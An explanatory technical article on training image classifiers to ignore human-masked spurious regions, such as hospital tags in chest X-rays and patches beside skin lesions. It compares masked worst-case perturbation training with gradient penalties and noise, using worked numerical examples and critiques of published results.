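# Adversarial Training Within Human-Specified Masks to Make Models Ignore Spurious Input Regions

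## What is a spurious input region, and what does a mask tell the model?

Adversarial training within human-specified masks trains a machine learning model to ignore parts of its input that should have no bearing on the answer. A person marks those parts on each training example with a mask. The training procedure then looks for changes inside the mask that would disrupt the prediction, and adjusts the model until such changes make little difference. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Half of the non-cancerous images in its collection show a colourful patch beside the lesion, so a model can score well by detecting the patch. The patch is a spurious input region because its presence predicts the label in this collection but has nothing to do with cancer. Most of the evidence about the method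 comes from small image classifiers like those in that study.

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest logit. The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over many labelled examples.

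The input gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input feature changes slightly, with the parameters held fixed. A large value at a pixel means that the output is sensitive to small changes there.

### Hospital tags in chest X-rays

A well-known example of a spurious region comes from pneumonia detection. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital was a strong predictor of the label. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and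 ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When tested on each training hospital separately, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. In a controlled experiment that makes the cause clearer, Zech and colleagues kept the overall pneumonia rate in the training set at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

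A network could recognise the hospital from the small metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, because the tokens differ between sites. Zech and colleagues saw this token highlighted when they examined a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. Retellings often say that the pneumonia model itself used the token, which goes slightly beyond this evidence. The token was the most visible of many clues. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 subregions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

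DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested COVID-19 detection models more directly by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

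In this pattern, which researchers call shortcut learning, the model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a spurious correlation can exist in the data without the model using it, and that being able to decode the hospital from a model's internal features does not prove that the model relies on that information.

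Recent work shows that the problem persists and is hard to prove. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a common type of vision model with 144 attention heads, components that weigh the parts of an image. One head concentrated on corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, and it still did so in 121 of those 123 after they retrained every layer on X-rays. Yet when they switched the head off in a diagnostic model, predictions changed no more often on those images than on the others (4.9% against 5.2%). They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the result would look the same if the diagnoses did not depend on the text at all.

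Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, report signs of a different shortcut in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. Chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays of patients who have one. The AUC for collapsed lung was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. The gap is small, and the drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images the team inspected by eye contained a drain despite a "no drain" label.

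### Why labels alone cannot rule the shortcut out

If two rules fit the training labels equally well, more careful training on the same labels does not help. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) shows this with images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model can classify these images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller, and nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended rule. A simple network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category.

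The same thing happens in an "X-ray" of four pixels. Let the first two pixels show the lungs, the third some background, and the fourth a hospital tag, with value 1 if the tag is present. There are two training images:

- Image A, pneumonia: (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 1)
- Image B, healthy: (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0)

Let the logit for "healthy" be fixed at 0, and let s be the logit for "pneumonia". A lung model could use s = 4(x₁ + x₂) − 4, and a tag model s = 4x₄ − 2. Both give s = 2 on image A and s = −2 on image B, so both assign a probability of 0.88 to the correct label each time, for a loss of 0.13. Minimising this loss therefore does not favour the lung model over the tag model. Their input gradients differ, (4, 4, 0, 0) for the lung model and (0, 0, 0, 4) for the tag model, but the ordinary loss does not include them.

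### The mask

A mask m is an array of the same shape as the input, with a 1 for each feature a person has marked as irrelevant and a 0 elsewhere. The features with a 1 form the masked region, and the rest are the core features. Each training example is a triplet (x, y, m) of an input, its label and its mask. In the four-pixel example, both images have the mask m = (0, 0, 0, 1).

Multiplying a proposed change ε by the mask m, pixel by pixel, sets the change to zero outside the masked region. This product is usually written ε ⊙ m, and here it equals (0, 0, 0, ε₄). Changing the tag in image A from 1 to 0 while leaving the lungs unchanged distinguishes the two models, which the labels could not do. The patient still has pneumonia, and the lung model still gives s = 2 and a loss of 0.13, but the tag model drops to s = −2 and its loss rises to 2.13.

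Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, demonstrated the effect on a real but tiny network. Their images were five pixels by five, and either of two rules predicted the labels perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule from every random starting point. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant and penalised the input gradient there, it learned the top-row rule instead.

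Each example needs its own mask because relevance depends on the label. In the photo collection ImageNet, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, found a visual feature, probably a mountain, that is spurious for the classes "ski" and "marmot" but essential for "valley" and "volcano". (Their own notation runs the other way, with a 1 on the core pixels.)

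A mask specifies only that the content of the masked region should not affect the answer for this example. That is a human judgement, and it can be debatable. For example, Singla and colleagues mention photographs of matches in which the glare of the flame hides the matchstick. The flame is not part of the matchstick, but it is decent evidence that one is there.

A mask does not specify which core features to use, or how to use them. A third model, s = (20/3)(x₁ − 0.6), uses only the first pixel. It fits both training images exactly as well as the lung model and also ignores the tag completely, so the mask does not favor either model. A 0 in the mask also does not guarantee that a feature is legitimate. If the third pixel recorded some quirk of the hospital's scanner, a model could rely on that pixel instead of the tag without violating the mask. This is a practical concern because researchers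 have found that most regions of a chest X-ray reveal the hospital. A mask of all zeros provides no information about the example, so people can annotate only part of a dataset.

### Worst-group accuracy

A model that relies on a shortcut can still have high average accuracy, because the examples on which the shortcut fails are often rare. Suppose that 90% of the pneumonia X-rays in a test set carry a hospital tag, but only 10% of the healthy ones do. A model that uses only the tag can be right 90% of the time, even though it misclassifies every untagged pneumonia image and every tagged healthy one. A model that uses the lungs and is right 86% of the time for every combination of diagnosis and tag has lower average accuracy.

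| Group | Images | Tag model correct | Lung model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 450 | 450 | 387 |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 50 | 0 | 43 |
| Healthy, tag | 50 | 0 | 43 |
| Healthy, no tag | 450 | 450 | 387 |
| Average accuracy | | 90% | 86% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 86% |

The tag model has the higher average accuracy, even though it misses every case of pneumonia without a tag. It has the lower worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

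Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed groups this way, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. For one dataset, they pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, with most birds in the training images on the matching background. A conventionally trained network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% in the worst group. On the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues report that ordinary training gave 77.3% accuracy on average and 55.9% in the worst group. The failures were concentrated in non-cancerous lesions without a patch, while accuracy on those with a patch was 96.5%.

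To form the groups for this measure, someone must already know the spurious feature, and a small group gives a noisy estimate. The definition of a group also varies between datasets. In two of the four that Heo and colleagues used, the groups are the labels, so the "worst group" is the class that the model performs worst on.

### From gradient penalties to worst-case changes

Ross and colleagues established this approach in 2017 by giving each example a mask and adding a gradient penalty, a loss term that shrinks the input gradient inside the masked region. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) changes the training data instead. A user looks at an explanation of a prediction and marks the components that should not have counted. The program then adds copies of the example with those components randomised and the label unchanged. On clothing images with a misleading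 grey patch in one corner, adding one such copy per training image raised a small network's test accuracy from 48% to 82%. The corrections came from a simulated user who made no mistakes. In a footnote, Teso and Kersting suggest that generating only the "adversarial" copies, those that influence the current model, may be more efficient.

Singla and colleagues scaled the idea up considerably in 2022, with more than a million masks for ImageNet. They added random noise to everything outside the core region during training and combined this with a gradient penalty. They too noted that adversarial corruptions could replace the noise. Heo and colleagues built their 2023 method around that substitution, training models against an estimate of the most damaging change inside the mask. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) applied the worst-case search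 to the gradient itself, penalising the largest masked gradient they could find within the allowed changes.

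## How does a mask become a worst-case training objective?

Heo and colleagues bring the mask into training as a second loss term. The first term is the ordinary loss on the example as it stands. The second is the loss on the most damaging version of the example that changes to the masked region alone can produce. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the sum over all examples (x, y, m):

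Σ { ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m; θ), y) }

f(x; θ) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss. The maximum is over every perturbation ε with all entries between −κ and κ. The researcher chooses the weight α and the perturbation budget κ before training.

### What each part does

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger α puts more weight on the masked worst case. The worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary (clean) loss, because the maximum includes ε = 0, which leaves the input unchanged. If the mask is all zeros, the two losses are equal, and the example contributes 1 + α times its clean loss.

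The budget κ has the same units as the input features. Together with the mask, it defines a box of inputs around each training example. Each masked feature can change by up to κ in either direction, while the core features stay fixed. For image A in the four-pixel X-ray, (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 1), a budget of 1 gives the inputs (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, t) with t anywhere from 0 to 2. The box can include values that no real image has, such as a tag twice as bright as the real one. If a patch covers 1,000 pixels, the box has 1,000 dimensions, and each pixel can change by up to κ independently of the others.

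The objective nests one optimisation inside another. The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and finds the perturbation ε that most increases the loss on each example. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss at that ε. Each adjustment can change which perturbation is worst, so training repeats the search at each step. The distribution of random noise, by contrast, does not depend on the model.

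For a linear model, a short formula gives the exact maximum loss. Deep networks have no such formula, so Heo and colleagues average the loss over random perturbations, use gradient steps to search for a perturbation with high loss, or compute an upper bound on the loss.

### An example with two weights

Take a logistic model with a core input x₁ and a masked input x₂. Its logit is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss for the label +1 is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Let both inputs be 1 and the label be +1, and compare two models:

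- The shortcut model has weights (1, 3), so s = 4 and the clean loss is 0.018.
- The core model has weights (3, 0.2), so s = 3.2 and the clean loss is 0.040.

The shortcut model has the lower clean loss, even though three quarters of its logit comes from the masked input. The most damaging perturbation moves x₂ against the sign of its weight, which lowers s by κ|w₂|. With κ = 1, x₂ falls to 0, the shortcut model's logit drops from 4 to 1, and its loss rises to 0.313. The core model's logit drops only from 3.2 to 3, giving a loss of 0.049. With α = 1, the full objective is 0.331 for the shortcut model and 0.089 for the core model. This reverses the ranking, as would any α above about 0.08 at this κ.

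The result depends heavily on κ:

| κ | Range of x₂ | Worst-case loss, shortcut model | Worst-case loss, core model | Full objective, shortcut model | Full objective, core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.313 | 0.049 | 0.331 | 0.089 |
| 2 | −1 to 3 | 2.127 | 0.059 | 2.145 | 0.099 |

With a tiny budget, the shortcut model still comes out ahead.

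### How large the budget must be

To see what counts as large enough, we can add an example from the other class, with both inputs and the label equal to −1. It produces the same losses as the first example. The masked input is now 1 in one class and −1 in the other, a gap of 2.

If κ is below 1, the masked input stays positive throughout one box and negative throughout the other. A model that uses only the masked input can then be correct at every point in both boxes. At κ = 1 the two ranges meet at 0, and such a model fails there.

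Even so, κ = 1 is not enough to make the masked input useless. A model with weights (3, 3) has a full objective of 0.051 at α = 1, lower than the core model's 0.089. The perturbation can erase the masked input but cannot reverse it. The worst-case loss is therefore the same as if the masked weight were zero, while a larger masked weight still lowers the clean loss.

At κ = 2, each example's masked input can take the value it has in the other class. The (3, 3) model's objective rises to 0.696, compared with 0.099 for the core model. With α = 1, the best masked weight is now zero for any positive core weight. In this example, the best masked weight is zero only when α(κ − 1) is at least 1, so a smaller α requires a larger κ.

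Heo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Decoy-MNIST, a synthetic dataset that places a coloured decoy beside each handwritten digit. The decoy indicates the correct label in the training images but a wrong one in the test images. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 15.1%. Training against perturbations from a gradient search (PGD-Ex) gave 19.1% with κ = 0.1, 62.5% with κ = 1 and 74.6% with κ = 2. Accuracy then fell to 57.0% with κ = 5, possibly because a larger box is harder to search.

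On the photographs of plant leaves, where the mask covers the background, accuracy was similar for every budget κ from 0.03 to 5. The shortcut there may be more fragile. Heo and colleagues found that even random noise in the background helped, and they suggest that the spurious features are "spiky or unstable". The κ needed therefore depends on the shortcut.

These budgets are far larger than those of ordinary adversarial training, which defends a model against changes that people would barely notice. A common limit is 8/255 per pixel, about 3% of the range from black to white, which is too small to remove a hospital tag or a coloured patch. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit in its experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

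### What happens when every pixel can change

Ordinary adversarial training is the case in which the mask is 1 everywhere, usually without the separate clean term. A large budget makes no sense in that case because a change big enough to erase a hospital tag could also turn a diseased lung into a healthy one, making the original label wrong. A mask that covers only the spurious region permits a large budget because the content of that region should not matter.

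Perturbing every pixel also treats core and spurious features alike. In the two-weight example, with both weights positive, the worst-case logit becomes (1 − κ)(w₁ + w₂), which depends on the weights only through their sum. At κ = 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.127 for the shortcut model and 0.184 for the core model, so full-image training would favour the shortcut model.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show that full-image training can even increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Their result is for linear regression with separate core and spurious inputs, and it depends on the type of budget. An ℓ∞ budget, the type in the masked objective, limits the change to each input separately. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing one input leaves less of the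 budget for the others.

For example, a model might have one core input and one spurious input, both equal to 1. If the model uses only the core input, an ℓ2 change of 1 brings its logit to 0. If it weights both inputs equally, both must fall to 0, which takes an ℓ2 change of √2, or about 1.41. Using the spurious input therefore makes the model harder to attack, even if that input is a poorer predictor.

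Under an ℓ∞ budget, a change of 1 is enough in both cases, so the spurious input offers no such advantage unless its scale is larger. For example, if the spurious input equals 3, a model that uses it alone withstands any ℓ∞ change below 3. In their regression setting, Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ1 budgets (which limit the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ2 budgets increased reliance on spurious features, whereas ℓ∞ budgets did so only when the spurious features had the larger scale. A bright tag or patch could well have that larger scale.

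Masked training removes this incentive. The perturbation cannot touch the core inputs, so moving weight onto the masked ones gives no protection against it.

### Does full-image adversarial training increase reliance on shortcuts?

Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. These were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks, two sizes of a standard design. Each size had one model for each of five ℓ2 budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

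One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The drop in accuracy from the same-class version to the random version measures how much a model relies on the background. This drop was larger than the conventionally trained baseline's for nine of the ten ℓ2 models, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the baseline.

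They repeated the comparison on the waterbird and landbird images, retraining only the last layer of each network. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than the baseline's for all ten models trained with ℓ2 budgets and six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ budgets. In some larger networks, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, an effect their theory does not explain.

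Adversarial training lowers accuracy in general, which could confound the results. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget scored 56.1% on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the baseline. Moayeri and colleagues therefore measured the ratio of accuracy on altered images to accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio stayed roughly constant on images with noise or blur, which leave objects in their usual surroundings. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in people's homes, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained models. This is consistent with greater reliance on backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and object rotation, so the backgrounds may not explain the whole drop.

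In a further experiment, they gave CIFAR-10 images a red or green tint that usually matched the class. When the test images kept the same pattern, an ordinarily trained network was more accurate under attack the more reliably the tint matched the class. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the common perturbation budget of 8/255. Small perturbations can't easily undo a change that large, so a network that relies on this shortcut can look more robust.

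Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which full-image perturbations help in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They studied linear classifiers on synthetic data with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a classifier on clean data, perturbed the data against it, and trained a second classifier on the result. When the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on test data without the correlation. When the correlation was strong, the perturbations helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. Generating new perturbations at every training step gave similar results. These conditions may not hold where masks matter most, since a spurious coloured patch is probably much easier to detect than a cancerous lesion.

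Luo and colleagues studied inverse adversarial training, a variant that also changes images to make the model more confident and uses the resulting outputs as training targets. On a subset of ImageNet, they measured how much heat maps of the model's attention overlapped with the background. As the confidence-raising changes grew stronger, the overlap increased more than it did under standard adversarial training. The comparison included no conventionally trained model, so it doesn't show that standard adversarial training itself increases reliance on backgrounds.

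In their other experiment, they removed the background from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell substantially for some classes but barely changed or even rose for others, so a mask that covered every background would discard useful evidence in some classes.

### What a worst-case loss of zero would establish

If the masked worst-case loss on a training example were zero, the model would assign probability 1 to the correct label everywhere in that example's box. Cross-entropy can approach zero but never reach it with finite logits.

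Predicting correctly throughout the box is a much weaker condition than being independent of the masked region. If the worst-case loss is below log 2, or 0.693, the model gives the correct label a probability above one half at every point in the box and therefore always predicts it. The shortcut model's worst-case loss at κ = 1 is 0.313, so its predictions are correct throughout the box even though it has a weight of 3 on the masked input.

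Either result covers only inputs that have exactly the same core features as a training example and differ from it by at most κ in each masked feature. A new patient's X-ray shows different lungs, so it lies outside every box even if its hospital tag is familiar. Heo and colleagues derive a related limit, for a simplified regression model with one core and one masked input, on how much the output can change when the masked input changes. The limit shrinks to zero if the loss is low at every possible input, which is far more than training on a finite set of boxes can ensure.

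Robustness to full-image attacks extends only partly to new images. Luo and colleagues compared eight training methods, and all of them were more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, by 2.9 to 10.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 to 19.7 on ImageNet. The gap for masked perturbations could be smaller or larger, so it has to be measured.

The conclusion also requires the true maximum of the loss, because a gradient search can miss a damaging perturbation elsewhere in the box. An upper bound on the loss over the whole box rules out such a perturbation if the bound is low enough.

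## Why not just penalise the gradient in the masked region?

A gradient penalty looks simpler than a worst-case search. It has no inner maximisation and no budget κ, and uses only the slope of the model's output at each training example. Ross and colleagues minimise this loss, summing the part in braces over all examples (x, y, m):

Σ { ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ₁ ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓ(log p₁ + … + log p_K)‖² } + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

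Here p₁ to p_K are the probabilities that the model assigns to the K classes, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The λ₁ term is the gradient penalty. The λ₂ term is weight decay, which discourages large parameters and so tends to make the output change more gradually.

This penalty can separate the lung model from the tag model in the four-pixel X-ray, which the ordinary loss could not do. With two classes, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the logit s, where p is the probability of pneumonia. On image A, p is 0.88, so the tag model's gradient at the tag pixel is −0.76 × 4, or about −3.05. Its square adds 9.3 to the tag model's penalty, and image B adds the same amount, while the lung model's penalty is zero.

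Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 0.0001 in most of their experiments. They recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy, and found that a tenfold error makes little difference. If λ₁ is much too large, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing. Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut.

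Another option is to simulate changes to the masked features, but that requires someone to decide what a sensible change looks like in each domain. Removing the features would assume that the masks are exact. A soft penalty avoids both problems.

Penalising the gradient has worked well in tests. One test used a version of Decoy-MNIST with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinarily trained network scored 55% on the test images. With the penalty, it scored about 96%, which is what the same network scores on digits without decoys.

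### Penalising other explanations

The input gradient is one of several ways to score how much each feature matters to a prediction, and researchers have built similar penalties from other scores. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). Contextual decomposition works through the network layer by layer, splitting each logit into a contribution from a chosen group of features and a remainder. CDEP penalises the difference between the group's contribution and a target, which is zero for a masked region.

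CDEP takes fewer computational resources to train. Minimising a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, and storing the extra values more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP computes its scores in the same forward pass as the prediction. It also lets researchers freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and adjust only the last few.

Rieger and colleagues tested both penalties on the skin lesions with a pretrained network. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training, 0.89 with CDEP and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. The comparison disadvantaged the gradient penalty, because memory limits forced them to use small batches and prevented a wide search over settings. CDEP's gain was also small, since leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88.

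Heo and colleagues got a very different ranking on their harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. Without pretraining, CDEP averaged 14.5% accuracy, no better than ordinary training (15.1%), while the gradient penalty averaged 72.5%. They also list penalties built on LIME (which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of an input), influence functions (which estimate how training examples affected a prediction) and human-readable concepts.

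### How a zero gradient can hide a large effect

Consider a model with a core input x₁ and a masked input x₂:

f = x₁ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks. At a training point with x₂ = 0, the unit is off, so the masked gradient and the penalty are both zero. But moving x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 5.

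A training point with x₂ = 1 would reveal the problem, because the slope there is 10. But a second unit can hide it there too. In the four-pixel X-ray, take the model

s = 10 · max(0, x₄ − 0.25) − 10 · max(0, x₄ − 0.75) − 2.5

This model uses only the tag. Its logit is −2.5 without a tag and 2.5 with one, so it classifies both training images correctly, with a loss of 0.08 on each. The logit rises only between x₄ = 0.25 and x₄ = 0.75. It is flat at 0 and 1, so the gradient penalty is zero on both images, and only weight decay penalises the model.

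Masked worst-case training with κ = 1 does detect the step, because it can lower image A's tag from 1 to 0, which raises the loss to 2.58. With κ = 0.25 or less, the perturbation stays on the flat part, so the training doesn't detect the step either.

More data of the same kind would not reveal this model's dependence on the tag. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* guarantees that if a model satisfies such constraints on a random sample of inputs, then with high probability it also satisfies them on average over new inputs, up to some slack. But the step model satisfies the zero-gradient constraint on every image whose tag value is 0 or 1, even though it depends entirely on the tag. The slack can also be large in practice. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, when Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained networks on small photographs,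 the gradients of the loss shrank on the training images but grew on the test images.

Some other explanation methods would detect the step. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. With a baseline that has no tag, the average slope for image A is 5. But on the harder Decoy-MNIST, Heo and colleagues reached an average accuracy of only 26.7% with a penalty on integrated gradients.

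The penalty is also harder to minimise with ReLU networks. In the first example, the masked gradient is 10 if x₂ is above the threshold of 0.5 and 0 if it is below. Shifting the threshold slightly doesn't change the penalty unless the threshold crosses a training point, so the penalty gives gradient descent no direction in which to shift it. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) notes that gradient descent on such a penalty is not guaranteed to work for ReLU networks. With GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, a network trained with a gradient penalty had almost the same accuracy as an adversarially trained one, on both clean and attacked images. That experiment tested ordinary adversarial robustness, without masks.

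### When the two approaches agree

Training on slightly perturbed inputs is nearly equivalent to penalising gradients. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed this for random noise on all inputs, and the argument also applies to noise on the masked features alone.

Let each masked feature receive independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². A Taylor expansion approximates f at the noisy input from its slopes and curvatures at the original one. Inserting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in it, which leaves

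average of (f(x + ε ⊙ m) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² Σ [ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − y) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ]

where the sum runs over the masked features. The squared gradient is the familiar penalty. The curvature term contains the error f(x) − y, and it drops out near a good fit. Individual errors need not be small for this. It is enough that they average out to zero at each x, as they do when the model predicts the mean of y for that x.

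With cross-entropy and two classes, the noise penalty is ½σ² p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the logit. Ross and colleagues' penalty has the factor (1 − 2p)² in place of p(1 − p), so the two penalties weight examples in opposite ways. For an undecided prediction (p = 0.5), p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25 and (1 − 2p)² is zero. For a confident one (p = 0.98), they are 0.02 and 0.92.

The worst case over a small box leads to a different formula. Each masked feature moves by κ in whichever direction raises the loss, so every feature adds to the damage:

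max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y) ≈ ℓ(f(x), y) + κ Σ |∂ℓ/∂xᵢ|

Adversarial changes add up instead of partly cancelling out as random ones do. They therefore penalise the absolute gradients of the loss, and this penalty grows in proportion to κ rather than to the square of the noise level.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived this approximation for perturbations of the whole image and checked it on CIFAR-10, where gradient penalties and adversarial training produced almost identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. They measured vulnerability with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a masked budget of κ = 1 is 200 times that maximum. They warn that the terms left out of the approximation can dominate when perturbations are not tiny.

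The shortcut model from the two-weight example, with weights (1, 3) and both inputs equal to 1, shows how quickly the approximation fails:

| κ | Estimated rise in loss from the gradient | Actual worst-case rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 2.109 |

The logit of this model is linear, so the error comes entirely from the loss. Cross-entropy is almost flat at a confident correct prediction, so the gradient there gives little indication of how steeply the loss rises further away. With α = 1 and κ = 1, the exact full objective is 0.331 for the shortcut model and 0.089 for the core model, but replacing the worst-case loss with its estimate gives 0.090 and 0.088.

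Ross and colleagues' penalty largely avoids this problem, because the summed log-probabilities remain steep when the model is confident, but it is still vulnerable to the hidden step, where the logit itself is flat at the training points.

### Why the gradient penalty needs a smooth model

A zero gradient at a training point limits how much the output can change nearby only if the gradient itself cannot change quickly. Suppose the slope along x₂ can change by at most B per unit of distance. If the slope starts at zero, it is at most Bδ after a distance δ, so the output changes by at most Bδ²/2. If the slope is zero at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the outputs there can differ by at most B/4, so a step of 5 between them requires B to be at least 20.

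Heo and colleagues make a related argument with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Their regression problem has a core input x₁ and a masked input x₂. Each input has a length scale τ, roughly the distance over which outputs stay similar. They treat the gradient penalty as extra observations that the slope along x₂ is exactly zero at every training point.

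If the only training point has label 1 and zero slope along x₂, the process predicts exp(−δ²/2τ²) when x₂ moves by δ from that point, where τ is the length scale. For δ = 1, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.14 if τ is 0.5, but only to 0.98 if τ is 5. The slope at the training point is zero in both cases, so the steadier output comes from the longer length scale.

Theorem 1 is meant to generalise this. Heo and colleagues treat the length scales as unknown and give 1/τ² a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, whose mean is a/b. A small a/b means a smooth function. For a move of δ in the masked input, they state that

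f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δa/b) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

where Θ indicates the order of growth and omits constants. They conclude that the output can remain steady only if a/b is small. Separate length scales could smooth the masked input alone, but a neural network has no such setting. Weight decay smooths the core features too, which can make the model less accurate.

The conclusion is plausible, but the proof does not establish the theorem as stated. One step in the chain of inequalities is only an approximation, which assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance along x₂ to every training point. The proof also treats some coefficients as constants when averaging over the length scales, although they depend on the length scales.

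Another, simpler objection is that reversing the sign of every label reverses the fitted function, so a positive lower bound that holds for one dataset must fail for the same dataset with its labels reversed. If every label is 0, the function is 0 everywhere and does not change, however large a/b is. Even a correct lower bound would not show that smoothing is sufficient, because the actual change could be large even when the bound is low.

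### The coverage bound for worst-case training

Theorem 2 gives an upper bound for a model trained to be robust:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (a/b) · δ_max · f_max

Here f_max is the largest output, and δ_max is the greatest distance along x₂ from any possible input to the nearest training point. The new quantity is C, which Heo and colleagues call coverage. They count an input as covered if its loss is below a small threshold φ, and C is the greatest distance along x₂ from any possible input to the nearest covered input. A smaller C therefore means better coverage.

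They argue that effective robust training lowers C, and so limits changes in the output without extra smoothing. But the bound also contains a/b, which smoothing lowers, and halving a/b tightens the bound as much as halving C. The theorem therefore does not show that robust training makes smoothing unnecessary, or the reverse.

Heo and colleagues never measure C, and doing so would require the correct answer for every possible input. C also doesn't account for the core feature. If one value of x₁ has low loss for every x₂, C is zero, even if the model relies heavily on x₂ at every other value of x₁.

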